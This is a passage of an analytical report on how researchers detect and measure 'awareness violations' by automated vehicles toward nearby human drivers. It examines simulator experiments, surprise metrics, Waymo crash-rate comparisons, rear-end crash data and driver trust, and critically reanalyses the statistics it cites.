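An analyst can therefore find a misreading without interviewing anyone. Vice's *Driving is social, autonomous cars aren't, argues computer scientist* reports an earlier example from Brown's collection, in which a driver took the safety gap in front of a car as an invitation to merge. The clip shows the misunderstanding but not whether the car's software had registered the other driver, so an analyst can't tell from it whether this was an awareness violation or a gap whose purpose was unclear.

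Researchers have since begun to record their own footage. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) describes how Hannah Pelikan of Linköping University rode self-driving shuttle buses over a long period, filming from several angles. She and her colleagues then searched the recordings for moments when an encounter didn't go smoothly and annotated them in detail. A sudden halt may be the safest choice technically, but it can confuse and frustrate the people around the bus.

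Brown used the same method in the United States. At four-way junctions, he says, the cars stop and then take a very long time to decide whether to go. Sometimes they set off at the same moment as another car and stop again. Drivers watching can't tell whether the car is going. The violation, if there is one, is in the timing, which a still image or a written incident report would probably not capture.

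None of this footage shows how often awareness violations occur. The 70 videos average about 15 minutes each, and people are more likely to upload a drive on which something happened. Researchers who film their own rides avoid that bias, but they still pick out the moments that went wrong. *Walking with Robots* (2026), which applies the approach to robots in a transit space, describes its aim as detailed analysis of small sections of data, not evaluation of the robots.

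Footage also becomes outdated quickly. Waymo's cars had become noticeably bolder at four-way stops by late 2025, so clips from 2023 are poor evidence of how they behave now. The YouTube videos also included Teslas, whose system relied on a human driver to supervise it, so the driver may have caused some of the hesitation in those clips.

### Asking drivers what they expected

Researchers can use video to see what drivers did and a questionnaire to learn what they expected to happen. Scarì and colleagues recommend a procedure that Lichtenthäler and colleagues designed to measure the legibility of robots. During the encounter, participants predict the vehicle's next move, say whether it will affect their own path, and rate their confidence. Afterwards they rate on a five-point scale whether the vehicle did what they expected and, if not, how surprising it was.

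Measuring both prediction and confidence is useful because a driver who is confidently wrong is in more danger than one who is wrong but hesitant. Suppose a vehicle makes room for a merging car by braking late and hard. If the experimenter stops the simulation after two seconds, most drivers will probably predict, many of them confidently, that it won't make room, and will report considerable surprise afterwards.

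A legible vehicle can still fail the driver, so the questionnaire should also ask what the vehicle *ought* to do. The answers would show whether drivers share an expectation. If 18 of 20 drivers say the vehicle should let the merging car in, a researcher has some basis for calling a refusal a violation. There is probably no shared norm to violate if the drivers split ten to ten.

Stopping the action to ask questions only works in a simulator, and Senaratne and colleagues point out that the questions can change what people pay attention to for the rest of the session. For example, a driver who is repeatedly asked about a blue car will start watching it. Asking at the end avoids this, but people forget details and generalise from the encounters they remember best.

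### The Delft merging experiment

In a simulator, researchers can stage the same encounter hundreds of times and record both sides of it. *Human-in-the-loop evaluation of autonomous driving agents in CARLA*, a master's thesis, put a human driver with a steering wheel among four AI driving agents. Most of the agents failed to avoid a collision when another car cut in on them, and the thesis concludes that live drivers expose failures that scripted traffic rarely triggers. One agent, which puts its intentions into words, sometimes stated an intention that seemed correct but didn't act on it.

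That thesis tested the software, while Scarì and colleagues also measured how the person in the other car experienced the encounter. They tested 20 people in ten pairs, giving each person a steering wheel, pedals and a virtual-reality headset that tracked their eyes. The road had one motorway lane and a slip road joining it, with a limit of 80 km/h. To set the starting conditions, the researchers used cruise control to hold both cars' speeds until the merging lane began, when a sound signalled the drivers to take over.

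The participants believed that they would meet only each other, but in half of the trials the other car was an automated vehicle running a modified version of Sadigh's interaction-aware controller. The researchers had given the controller a more realistic model of the car's motion, which meant retuning the weights in its reward function. After ten practice merges, each participant drove 40 trials, ten in each of four conditions, in random order.

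| The participant | The other car | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Drives on the motorway | A human driver merges | 2 |
| Merges from the slip road | A human driver is on the motorway | 1 |
| Drives on the motorway | An automated vehicle merges | 5 |
| Merges from the slip road | An automated vehicle is on the motorway | 6 |

Scarì and colleagues ran 200 trials for each condition and report that the difference in collisions between human and automated partners is not statistically significant. Adding the rows together gives 3 collisions in 400 trials against 11 in 400. The second rate is nearly four times the first, but the difference still falls just short of significance at the usual 0.05 threshold (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.055).

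The two human conditions describe the same merges, because the driver on the motorway and the driver on the slip road are the two members of a pair. Ten pairs completed 20 such merges each, which makes 200 merges, not 400. In the automated conditions, both members of a pair had the same role and each met an automated vehicle, so there were 400 encounters.

Each collision, however, seems to appear in the table only once. If the researchers had counted every human collision from both drivers' sides, the two human rows would be equal, but they are 2 and 1. The fairest comparison is therefore probably 3 in 200 (1.5%) with 11 in 400 (2.75%). This raises the *p*-value to about 0.4, which still assumes that repeated merges by the same 20 people are independent.

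This doesn't show that the automated vehicle was as safe as a person. An experiment would need about 2,100 merges of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between collision rates of 1.5% and 2.75%. Collisions are too rare to be a useful measure in a study of this size, so there is good reason to measure other things.

The car already on the motorway usually stayed ahead of the car merging from the slip road. Merging drivers went first less often when the car on the motorway was automated, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.024).

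Another measure was how long drivers looked at the other car. The software counted a look whenever the driver's gaze turned far enough sideways to take in the other vehicle, or past 50 degrees, because drivers often only glance roughly toward a car beside them. Participants spent significantly longer looking at automated vehicles than at human-driven ones from taking control to the end of the merge, in both lanes. Scarì and colleagues interpret this as a sign of higher workload, assuming that drivers look more at a car that is harder to understand.

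That may be right, but the comparison uses total looking time, which a slower merge would raise even if the driver's attention were no different. A driver who looks at the other car for 2.5 seconds of a 10-second merge and 3.5 seconds of a 14-second merge spends a quarter of the time looking at it in both.

Throughout each trial, the participants also pressed buttons on the steering wheel to report how safe they felt. When the merging car crossed the lane line, they reported feeling safe less often, and unsafe more often, if the other car was automated. In their discussion, Scarì and colleagues single out the condition in which the participant merged and the automated vehicle was on the motorway.

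Afterwards, 13 of the 20 participants said they had noticed that cars of different colours behaved differently. The two participants' cars were yellow and blue, and the automated ones were green and grey. One participant wrote that the green car "didn't know what he wanted to do", and another called the green and grey cars aggressive and reckless. Of the 13, seven said they became more cautious with the odd cars, five said they took the initiative, for instance by speeding up to get ahead, and one barely changed. These comments are perhaps the strongest evidence in the study, because nobody had told the participants that any car was automated.

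The colours are also a weakness. A driver who decides early that green cars are strange can watch them more closely for the rest of the session, however those cars behave. Some of the extra looking may therefore reflect the driver's memory of green cars rather than how readable the car was in that merge. The questionnaire then asked specifically about colour, which invited people to find a difference, as Scarì and colleagues acknowledge.

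Several other features of the set-up limit the results. The simulated cars had no rear-view mirrors, so drivers had to turn their heads to see a car beside them. The headsets tired people, which may have made them look around less in later trials. The participants averaged 25.7 years old and were mostly students and researchers at Delft, many of them familiar with automated driving. The results don't show how older drivers who have never thought about these vehicles would react.

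The researchers also excluded all 14 collisions from the later analysis because they wanted to study typical merges. That is reasonable for measuring typical looking times, but the collisions are the first place to look for awareness violations. Eleven of them involved the automated vehicle, and its failure to respond to the driver may have caused some. Excluding them probably makes the automated vehicle look slightly better than it was.

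The experiment did not measure human awareness or count violations. Collisions and merging order depend on the human driver as well as the vehicle, and a driver can feel unsafe beside a car that has predicted their behavior perfectly. Such a simulator study could measure awareness almost directly. Researchers could log the controller's predictions of how the driver would respond and compare them with what the driver did. They could then look for merges in which the controller predicted that the driver would go first but closed the gap anyway, or predicted that the driver would yield when the driver had clearly sped up.

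### Surprise in the vehicle's own software

Dahn, Fuchs and Gross, in *Situation Awareness for Autonomous Agents* (2018), proposed that a robot can test itself while working, without a simulator, by comparing its predictions with what happens. They define a situation as the set of facts that matter to the robot's goal, and surprise as the difference between the situation the robot predicted and the one it then finds. Any surprise means that the robot had a faulty prediction model or lacked a relevant fact.

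If an automated vehicle's software predicts that the car on the slip road will drop behind, and two seconds later that car is ahead, the software's model of the driver was wrong. The software can log such errors automatically in every encounter, and a developer can search the logs for the worst cases. Dahn and colleagues developed the idea for a robot arm that shares a workspace with a person, so their version can't be assumed to work unchanged on a motorway.

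The test can show that awareness was missing but, as its developers point out, not that it was present. If the software never detects a car, it makes no prediction for that car to contradict, so a vehicle that misses most of the cars around it can still produce a log with no surprises. The test also wouldn't flag a planner that correctly predicts that a driver will go first and cuts in anyway.

### Surprise to the people around it

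Researchers can also estimate how surprising a vehicle's behaviour would be to someone watching it. Dinparastdjadid, Supeene and Engström (2023), in *Measuring Surprise in the Wild*, did this at Waymo with a neural network trained on recorded traffic. Given a scene, the network outputs probabilities for where each vehicle will be at later moments. The researchers then compared what a vehicle did with what the network had predicted a second or two earlier.

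The standard measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the event:

surprisal = −ln *P*(*x*)

An improbable event has a high surprisal. The trouble is that the most likely event also scores above zero, although nobody is surprised when the most likely thing happens. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues therefore proposed Residual Information, which compares the event with the likeliest alternative:

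residual information = ln(*P*max / *P*(*x*))

*P*max is the probability of the most likely outcome. For example, the network might give the car ahead a 70% chance of keeping its speed, 25% of easing off and 5% of braking hard.

| What the car ahead does | Probability | Surprisal | Residual Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its speed | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Eases off | 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.03 |
| Brakes hard | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.64 |

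The difference matters more for positions, which vary continuously. To apply surprisal, a researcher has to divide the road into slots, and the score depends on their width. Suppose the network predicts a car's position two seconds ahead with a typical error of two metres, but the driver brakes and the car ends up six metres short of the prediction. Surprisal is about 6.1 with one-metre slots and 8.4 with ten-centimetre slots. Residual Information needs no slots and is 6² / (2 × 2²) = 4.5. If the typical error had been four metres, it would be only 1.1, because the same braking is less surprising to an observer who was less certain of the car's position.

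A measure based only on a car's position is slow to detect braking, because the position hardly changes at first. The researchers' other measure, Antithesis, compares an older forecast with a newer one for the same future moment. It adds up *new* × ln(*new* / *old*) over the outcomes that seemed unlikely before and have become more likely. If the probability of hard braking rises from 5% to 90%, Antithesis is 0.9 × ln 18 ≈ 2.6.

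Antithesis ignores changes in belief that only resolve uncertainty between outcomes already expected. For example, a car on a motorway has its turn signal on, and the network gives equal odds to a lane change and to the driver having forgotten to switch the signal off. When the car starts to move over, the probability of a lane change rises to 95%. Antithesis is zero because a lane change was already one of the expected outcomes, whereas Bayesian surprise, the usual measure of a change in belief, would be about 0.5.

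The researchers tried the measures on two events that Waymo vehicles recorded between other cars, a sudden cut-in and an abrupt stop during a right turn. They chose both events because they were surprising, so the test shows that the measures respond to such events but not how often they would raise false alarms in ordinary traffic. The size of the peaks also varied with the settings. Using a longer stretch of past data gave higher and earlier peaks for Antithesis, while changing how far ahead the predictions extended had no clear effect. A developer would have to choose the settings and the alarm threshold separately.

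A lot of surprising behaviour doesn't matter. A car that stops abruptly on a parallel road, or changes lane away from the observer, may surprise the observer but doesn't require a response. Dinparastdjadid and colleagues say that a surprise measure needs a way to filter out such events, but they leave open how best to do it.

A developer could look for awareness violations by applying the measure to its own vehicles' movements, from the viewpoint of each human driver nearby. This would cover every recorded encounter, including those where the other driver coped and nobody complained. The scores could not establish whether a violation occurred, because the network learns what drivers usually do, not what they should do. If the developer kept retraining the network on traffic full of its own vehicles' aggressive cut-ins, those cut-ins would score lower every year. The scores are best used to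 decide which encounters people should review.

### Timing a late response

An automated vehicle may respond correctly but too late, and to judge whether it was late, researchers need to know when a good driver would have responded. Engström, Liu and colleagues argue in *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* that fixed reaction times don't work for this, because people respond faster when a situation is more urgent and many conflicts have no obvious moment from which to measure the reaction. For example, when a car approaches on a side road at a steady speed, the only sign that it won't stop is that it fails to slow down.

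Their solution is to start the clock at the first surprising evidence. The brake lights of a car nearing a red light don't count, whereas the brake lights of a car on an open freeway do. An annotator marks that moment on the video, and then the moment when the danger has become plain. The time between the two is called the ramp-up time. The researchers fitted a line to 36 recorded rear-end crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was alert and watching the road:

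response time = 0.63 + 0.47 × ramp-up time

If the danger takes two seconds to become plain (the ramp-up time), the predicted response time is 1.57 seconds. An automated vehicle that starts braking after 2.5 seconds is then 0.93 seconds late, and at 80 km/h it travels 21 metres in that time. The prediction is only a rough guide, since ramp-up time accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the drivers' response times, and all 36 events were of one type.

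Waymo calls its reference driver of this kind NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022), its software avoided more collisions than NIEON in simulations of fatal crashes. The comparison is demanding because NIEON never gets tired or distracted.

This method finds little besides failures to react to danger, because the model applies only to conflicts in which someone has to brake or swerve at once. By this definition, an automated vehicle has not responded late if it hesitates for 20 seconds at a four-way stop while three drivers wait for it, or if it never makes room for merging cars but always brakes in time to avoid hitting them.

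### From findings to a rate

A count of violations from any of these methods means little until it is divided by the amount of driving. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), using Waymo's own reports, puts the company's driverless mileage in San Francisco at 0.07 million miles in 2022 and 13.5 million in 2024. If violations had risen from 5 to 500 over that period, the rate would still have fallen from about 71 to 37 per million miles.

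Other companies publish very limited mileage figures or none, and IIHS notes that no national rule requires them to publish any. So outsiders can't calculate even this much for most fleets.

Violations per mile is also a crude measure, because some miles involve far more encounters with other drivers than others. Suppose a fleet commits ten violations in 1,000 miles of city driving, where it meets another driver at a junction five times a mile, and four in 1,000 miles of motorway driving, where someone merges next to it once every five miles. The city rate is two and a half times the motorway rate per mile, but only a tenth of it per encounter (one in 500 against one in 50). The rate per encounter also depends on the rule for when an encounter begins, such as when two cars are due to reach the same point within three seconds of each other.

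Human drivers commit awareness violations too, so a violation rate also needs a human baseline. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) shows one way to get it. The study uses Waymo and Lyft driving data from junctions that have no traffic lights and give every approach equal right of way, and compares human drivers who meet an automated vehicle with human drivers who meet each other. Without equal priority, drivers might seem to yield more to automated vehicles only because those vehicles were more often on the main road.

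Whether an automated vehicle does better than human drivers can depend on the choice of baseline. The Delft participants provided a baseline of ordinary driving, mistakes included, while Engström and colleagues left out events in which the driver was drowsy or looking away. An automated vehicle could easily do better than the first group and worse than the second.

Two people who watch the same encounters have to agree on which are violations, but high agreement can be misleading when violations are rare. Suppose two raters each judge the same 200 merges. Both call the same six violations, the first rater alone calls another six, the second alone calls another eight, and neither sees a violation in the remaining 180. They agree on 186 of the 200 merges, or 93%, but on only six of the 20 that at least one of them called a violation.

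But the first rater found violations in 6% of merges and the second in 7%, so they would have agreed on about 87.8% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this:

κ = (0.93 − 0.878) / (1 − 0.878) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Only six cases appear in both sets, although the totals are similar (12 and 14).

Disagreement this large would hide most differences between two versions of the software. Engström and colleagues handled a similar problem by having two people independently mark the key moments in each video, then discuss any marks that differed by 0.3 seconds or more. Raters of awareness violations have a harder job, since they must also judge what a driver could reasonably count on. They would need written rules on which driver they are judging for, what that driver may expect and how soon the response has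 to come. Showing them the encounters as plain moving boxes would also help, because they couldn't tell which car is automated.

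## Effects on trust and safety

The claim that awareness violations harm trust and safety combines five smaller claims, and each needs its own evidence:

1. When an automated vehicle does not do what a human driver was counting on, the driver misreads it.
2. Drivers who misread it react in riskier or costlier ways.
3. Some of those reactions cause collisions.
4. Drivers who go through this repeatedly come to trust automated vehicles less.
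5. Drivers with less trust have worse encounters with the vehicles later.

Between 2021 and 2024, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's driverless cars about 0.26 times per million miles, counting only two-vehicle crashes serious enough to report to the police. If a fleet with this crash rate committed 50 awareness violations per million miles, only about one violation in 190 would end in such a crash, even if violations caused all of them. Crash data therefore can't show how common violations are, and if most violations do harm, they must do it in some other way.

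### How drivers react

There is good evidence that drivers misread automated vehicles, but it comes from individual cases. In one of Brown's clips, a driver took a car's safety gap as an invitation to merge, and a participant in the Delft experiment thought the automated car was indecisive.

How drivers react after misreading the car is less clear. Some of the Delft participants became more cautious around the odd cars, and others took the initiative. Scarì and colleagues list earlier studies in which people followed an automated car, met one at a junction, overtook one on a rural road or negotiated a narrow passage with one. Most of these studies used scripted cars, and in others researchers hid a human driver inside a car that participants believed was automated. These experiments show how people treat a car they think is automated, but not what they do when real driving software does not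 behave as they expect.

Most reactions probably delay drivers without endangering anyone. A driver who brakes from 50 to 30 km/h at 2 m/s² and then returns to 50 at 1 m/s² loses about 1.7 seconds. Whether a reaction ends in a collision depends on the other driver's attention as well as on the automated vehicle.

Suppose an automated vehicle and the car 20 metres behind it are both travelling at 50 km/h when the automated vehicle brakes to a stop. The driver behind reacts, then brakes at 6 m/s².

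| | Automated vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² | Automated vehicle brakes at 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Driver behind reacts after 1 second | No collision | No collision, 6 metres to spare |
| Driver behind looks away and reacts after 2.5 seconds | No collision, 11 metres to spare | Collision at about 48 km/h |

When an automated vehicle brakes hard and an inattentive driver hits it from behind, both the braking and the inattention were necessary for the crash. An insurer would probably blame the driver behind. But if the automated vehicle had no good reason to brake so hard, it also committed an awareness violation.

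### How often robotaxis crash

The main independent comparison of automated vehicles with human drivers is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the IIHS. Operators of automated vehicles had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA, while human drivers' crashes appear in police records only if someone calls the police. The researchers therefore read the operators' description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. About 22% of the 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged met that standard. Only Waymo publishes the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate, so the comparison rests on 64 crashes of its driverless cars.

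Waymo publishes its own comparison, which is more recent and covers more than five times as many miles.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2021 to 2024 | Up to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | About 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Crashes counted | Those a person would report to the police | Those with any reported injury |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 0.67 |
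| Human crashes per million miles | 4.06 | 3.77 |
| Difference | 68% lower | 82% lower |

Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The two analyses are not independent, because they share the miles driven up to 2024 and rely on reports that Waymo files. Still, both show a large difference, and both count crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The size of the difference depends heavily on the human baseline. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put human drivers' injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, while Waymo puts them at 6.71. Waymo increases the police figures by almost half because it estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and it gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues make neither adjustment, and their figures cover the wider urban area, including Oakland. The rate for Waymo's cars in the city, 0.67,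 is 90% below Waymo's baseline but only 47% below theirs. The rates differ somewhat in period and definition, but the choice of baseline clearly accounts for much of the reported reduction.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate, since nobody inside can be hurt. The Waymo was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes. Jang (2026) estimated in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven vehicles in the share of crashes that injure someone. This doesn't affect the 68% figure, because that figure includes crashes without injuries.

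Neither analysis covers freeways, because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the period Teoh and colleagues studied, and Waymo limited its comparison to surface streets. These crash rates therefore do not apply to freeway merges, the focus of most research on interaction-aware controllers.

Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't list untouched vehicles either. Suppose a robotaxi stops for no reason, and the driver behind swerves into the next lane and hits a third car. NHTSA's original rules required the operator to report such a crash if its vehicle had contributed, but Waymo's comparison excludes it. Police data likewise omit human drivers who brake suddenly and drive away from the crash behind them. These omissions would bias the comparison only if automated vehicles cause more of these crashes per mile than people do, which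 these data can't show.

The human figures also include drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), institute president David Harkey concluded that "on a limited scale, these driverless cars are safer than human drivers". The evidence supports this well for Waymo on surface streets, but the results for individual cities are less certain. Waymo's crash rate was 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where it had only two crashes.

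### Crashes from behind

If automated vehicles often surprised the drivers behind them, those drivers should hit them more often than they hit other cars. Reports from California's early tests seemed to fit this pattern. According to *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* (2019), human drivers hit the automated vehicle from behind in 58% of crashes over the 28 months ending in January 2017. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) cites a finding that test vehicles were more likely to be in rear-end crashes in automated mode than under manual control, but the finding did not distinguish which vehicle hit the other.

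If an automated vehicle is hit from behind in a high share of its crashes, that is only weak evidence that it brakes badly. A vehicle that never ran into anyone would be the one in front in all of its rear-end crashes, however smoothly it stopped.

Over the 50 million miles that Teoh and colleagues studied, Waymo vehicles ran into the car ahead in two two-vehicle crashes and were hit from behind in 13. At the human rate, there would have been about 22 of each. Per mile, Waymo's rate of hitting cars ahead was therefore 91% lower than the human rate, and its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower.

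The second result is less certain than the first. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 65% below the rate for human drivers to 3% above it, so the true rates could be about the same. But a much higher rate for Waymo's cars is unlikely, which is evidence against the idea that their surprise braking routinely causes crashes.

In Waymo's newer data, rear-end collisions between vehicles show the smallest improvement of any type of injury crash. There were 88, compared with 169 expected from the human baseline, a reduction of 48%, while collisions between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected for human drivers. Waymo's summary doesn't separate crashes in which its car hit another vehicle from those in which its car was hit, but the earlier figures suggest that other drivers ran into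 Waymo's cars in most of them.

This type of crash may have improved least for several reasons. A careful automated vehicle can avoid hitting the car in front much more easily than it can avoid being hit from behind. Operators count alleged injuries, and a passenger may report neck pain after a slow impact that two private drivers would have settled between themselves. The vehicles may also sometimes stop in ways that the drivers behind don't expect.

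Jang examined rear-end crashes without using mileage, so the analysis could include all American operators. The method, called quasi-induced exposure, divides the number of times a group of vehicles rear-ended others by the number of times they were rear-ended. The ratio for human drivers is 1. For driverless vehicles in the more serious crashes from 2021 to 2024, it was 0.121, meaning they rear-ended others about once for every eight times they were rear-ended.

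The method assumes that other drivers hit a vehicle in proportion to how much it drives. Frequent sudden braking would violate that assumption. If a fleet hit 10 cars and 10 drivers hit it, its ratio would be 1. If it still hit 10 cars but started braking so abruptly that 20 drivers hit it, the ratio would fall to 0.5, and the fleet would look twice as careful.

Jang recognised the problem and checked whether the vehicles were stationary at the moment of impact. In rear-end crashes, 52% of the automated vehicles had stopped, compared with 65% of human-driven ones. Jang therefore concluded that the data show no sign of the bias.

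That check can't settle the question. In the crash in the table above, the automated vehicle brakes hard, stops after 2.3 seconds, and is hit about 0.3 seconds later. A report would truthfully record it as stationary. The lower share also means that more of the automated vehicles were still moving when they were hit, and some may have been braking.

Jang found a much larger difference in sideswipes between vehicles going in the same direction. In 65% of these the automated vehicle was stationary, compared with 6% for human drivers. Other drivers seem to scrape past stopped automated vehicles fairly often. Some of those vehicles may have sensibly stopped to avoid a car drifting towards them, and others may have stopped where other drivers didn't expect it. Only the second group would include awareness violations, and the totals don't separate the two groups.

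### Unexpected braking or inattention?

Few studies separate a vehicle's braking from the following driver's inattention as causes of rear-end crashes. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) comes fairly close, because it sorts these crashes by what the Waymo was doing. Waymo's vehicles were in 14 real rear-end collisions and two simulated ones, and in all but one the other vehicle hit the Waymo. In eight of the real collisions, the Waymo had stopped or was slowing gradually for traffic or a signal. Those eight look like mistakes by the drivers behind, who should have expected a gradual stop at a signal, although the summary doesn't show what they were looking at.

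*Divergent Effects of Factors on Crashes under Autonomous and Conventional Driving Modes* (2021) estimates that deceleration raised the odds of a crash being rear-end by 49% in automated mode, but it did not stand out as a factor in conventional driving. If half of crashes would otherwise be rear-end, a 49% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 60%. But deceleration includes both gentle stops at red lights and emergency stops for shadows, so the result doesn't show that the vehicles braked unexpectedly.

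Limitations in crash reports make safety effects harder to study. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) traces the causes of intersection crashes in detail, but examines only associations with the traffic environment for rear-end crashes, because those reports contain little about how the crash unfolded. Operators also write the crash descriptions. When Jang used a language model to identify who hit whom from these descriptions, the model identified only seven of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact area showed that the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle. Jang used the recorded contact areas instead for the main result.

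The best available clue is in the detailed results of Teoh and colleagues, who judged whether the automated vehicle was the main contributor to each crash, regardless of whether it hit someone or was hit. Their data include 53 police-reportable rear-end crashes, from all operators and with or without a safety driver. The automated vehicle hit someone in only three of these, but was or may have been the main contributor in seven. So in at least four of the other 50 crashes (8%), the researchers thought the automated vehicle may have been mostly responsible even though it hit no one. The number is small and based on operators' descriptions, but it shows that being hit from behind doesn't clear the vehicle of responsibility either.

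Some cases are easy to judge. In September 2026 a Waymo in Atlanta had stopped in a left-turn lane for a red light when a car moved into the lane and hit it from behind. A passenger in the Waymo alleged a moderate injury, according to the report to NHTSA reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Another report in The Machine Record describes a crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, before 3 a.m. in June 2026, in which a speeding SUV crossed two lanes and hit a Waymo waiting at a red light. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. In both cases the other driver entered the lane after the Waymo had stopped, so abrupt braking could not have surprised them. Neither crash is evidence of an awareness violation, though both count as Waymo crashes in comparisons that ignore fault.

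To sort the harder cases, an investigator would need the vehicle's braking record and its sensor data on the car behind. The investigator could then compare stops that ended in a crash with stops by the same fleet, at similar speeds, that didn't. Harder braking before the crashes, with nothing in the road to justify it, would point to the software. If the braking was the same but the drivers behind had been closer or slower to respond, that would point to those drivers.

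Developers can also reduce the risk of rear-end crashes without deciding who is to blame. *Situation-Aware Left-Turning Connected and Automated Vehicle Operation at Signalized Intersections* criticises existing left-turn controllers for ignoring the intent of the driver behind, and proposes one that accounts for how aggressively that person is driving. Unless an emergency stop is needed, a vehicle that detects someone following too closely can start slowing earlier to give that driver more time to react.

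### Three layers of trust

Research on automation commonly divides trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general tendency to trust machines. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, so the same driver may rely on an automated vehicle at a quiet junction but not on a wet slip road at night. Learned trust comes from the driver's own experience and from what other people have told or shown them.

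Awareness violations mostly affect learned trust. Comparing people who have met automated vehicles with people who haven't may not separate learned trust from an existing disposition to trust, since enthusiasts may live or drive where the vehicles are common. A better design would measure the same people's trust before and after a violation.

Existing measures suit passengers better than other drivers. Scarì and colleagues recommend a scale from technology research that asks how people feel about completing a task with the help of automation. This makes sense for a robotaxi passenger, but a driver on the slip road isn't using the automation. Their framework also draws on questions from robotics about whether the encounter was free of obstruction, whether the person could keep their preferred speed and what their overall impression was. These questions fit a merge well, but they measure how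 safe and comfortable the encounter was, and a driver can feel safe because they distrust the vehicle and stay well away from it.

The Delft experiment measured perceived safety but not trust, so it did not test whether trust fell over the 40 trials or recovered afterwards. Its participants' unease around the automated car makes it plausible that bad encounters lower trust.

Waymo's ride numbers in California show that many people are willing to be passengers, but they don't measure how much other drivers trust the vehicles. Passengers choose the service and can stop using it, whereas a driver stuck behind a robotaxi has no choice. The same person may enjoy riding in a robotaxi and get angry at one while driving, so a survey that asks only whether people would ride in an automated vehicle can't show how much they trust one in the next lane.

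### How quickly trust recovers

A simple calculation shows why trust might recover slowly. The driver from the earlier example has seen 20 automated vehicles in a row give way at stop signs and puts the chance that the next one will at about 95%. If one then fails to give way, the estimate falls to 21 out of 23, or 91%. The driver needs another 21 good encounters to return to the original estimate.

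This assumes that the driver gives every encounter equal weight. People tend to give failures more weight, and laboratory studies of automation have generally found that trust falls faster after a failure than it grows with success. If one bad encounter counts as much as five good ones, recovery takes 105 good encounters, or more than three months for a driver who meets one automated vehicle a day.

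Drivers who change lane whenever an automated vehicle appears would take longer to find out that the software has improved, because they have fewer encounters with the vehicles. Whether real drivers behave like this is an open question. Answering it would take a study that follows the same drivers for months in a city where the vehicles are common.

People also learn from encounters they weren't part of. The video of the Waymo at the traffic break had millions of views, though only a few dozen drivers can have been close enough to see it happen. Teoh and colleagues write that two notorious crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down the programmes responsible for them. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian, and a Cruise vehicle later dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. A severe crash in another city may therefore affect a driver's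 trust more than anything the local robotaxis do, and a company can lose trust because of a competitor's mistake.

### Does less trust make driving worse?

The claim that lower trust leads to worse encounters is the weakest of the five, because too much trust is dangerous too. Experiments have found that some drivers follow a car more closely, or accept a shorter gap in front of it, when they believe it is automated. They may expect it to brake smoothly and give way. If they're wrong, the shorter gap leaves them too little room.

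In the earlier example, an attentive driver 20 metres behind could stop in time even when the automated vehicle braked hard. At 12 metres, the same driver, still reacting in one second, would hit it at about 17 km/h. A wary driver 36 metres back would avoid a collision even after looking away for 2.5 seconds. In car-following, a loss of trust can therefore make the road safer, although the longer gaps take up more road space.

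Distrust can also make people take more risks, and may have done so when Delft participants sped up to get ahead of the odd cars. A driver who doesn't believe a robotaxi will move off may cross the centre line to overtake it. Lower trust would worsen encounters like these while improving others.

Drivers' trust should match how the vehicle behaves, and awareness violations harm that match most when they depart from its usual behavior. If a fleet makes room in 95% of merges, drivers will come to count on it, and the remaining 5% will catch them unprepared. If it makes room in half of them, few drivers will rely on it, so each refusal is less of a surprise. The more reliable fleet commits fewer violations, but each one may be more dangerous. Planners that adapt to a driver's estimated trust would need to account for trusting drivers being the least prepared for a refusal.

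### Do violations matter if crashes are rare?

The low crash rate is a strong argument that awareness violations matter little for safety. If surprising behaviour by automated vehicles often led to crashes, the effect should be clearest in crashes where they are hit from behind, and Waymo's rate for those is no higher than the human rate and probably lower. People also constantly surprise one another on the road, and the human rate already includes the resulting crashes. In Smart Cities Dive, Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, which represents state road safety offices, calls for judging the technology by "consistent data collected over millions of miles" rather than by a single viral video.

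The opposing argument is that crash rates leave out most of the burden on other people because they only count collisions. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that reviewed hundreds of incidents. San Francisco officials said police often have to help with stalled robotaxis, and the cars froze in place across the city during a power cut. Austin officials said Waymos had obstructed emergency crews, including during the response to a mass shooting in March 2026.

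Many of these incidents are not awareness violations, since a car that loses contact with its support staff would block the road regardless of what its software detected about the drivers behind it. But they delay other drivers just as much. If a robotaxi blocks a lane used by 600 cars an hour for ten minutes, and the queue then clears at 1,800 cars an hour, about 150 drivers are delayed by an average of five minutes each, or 12.5 hours in total.

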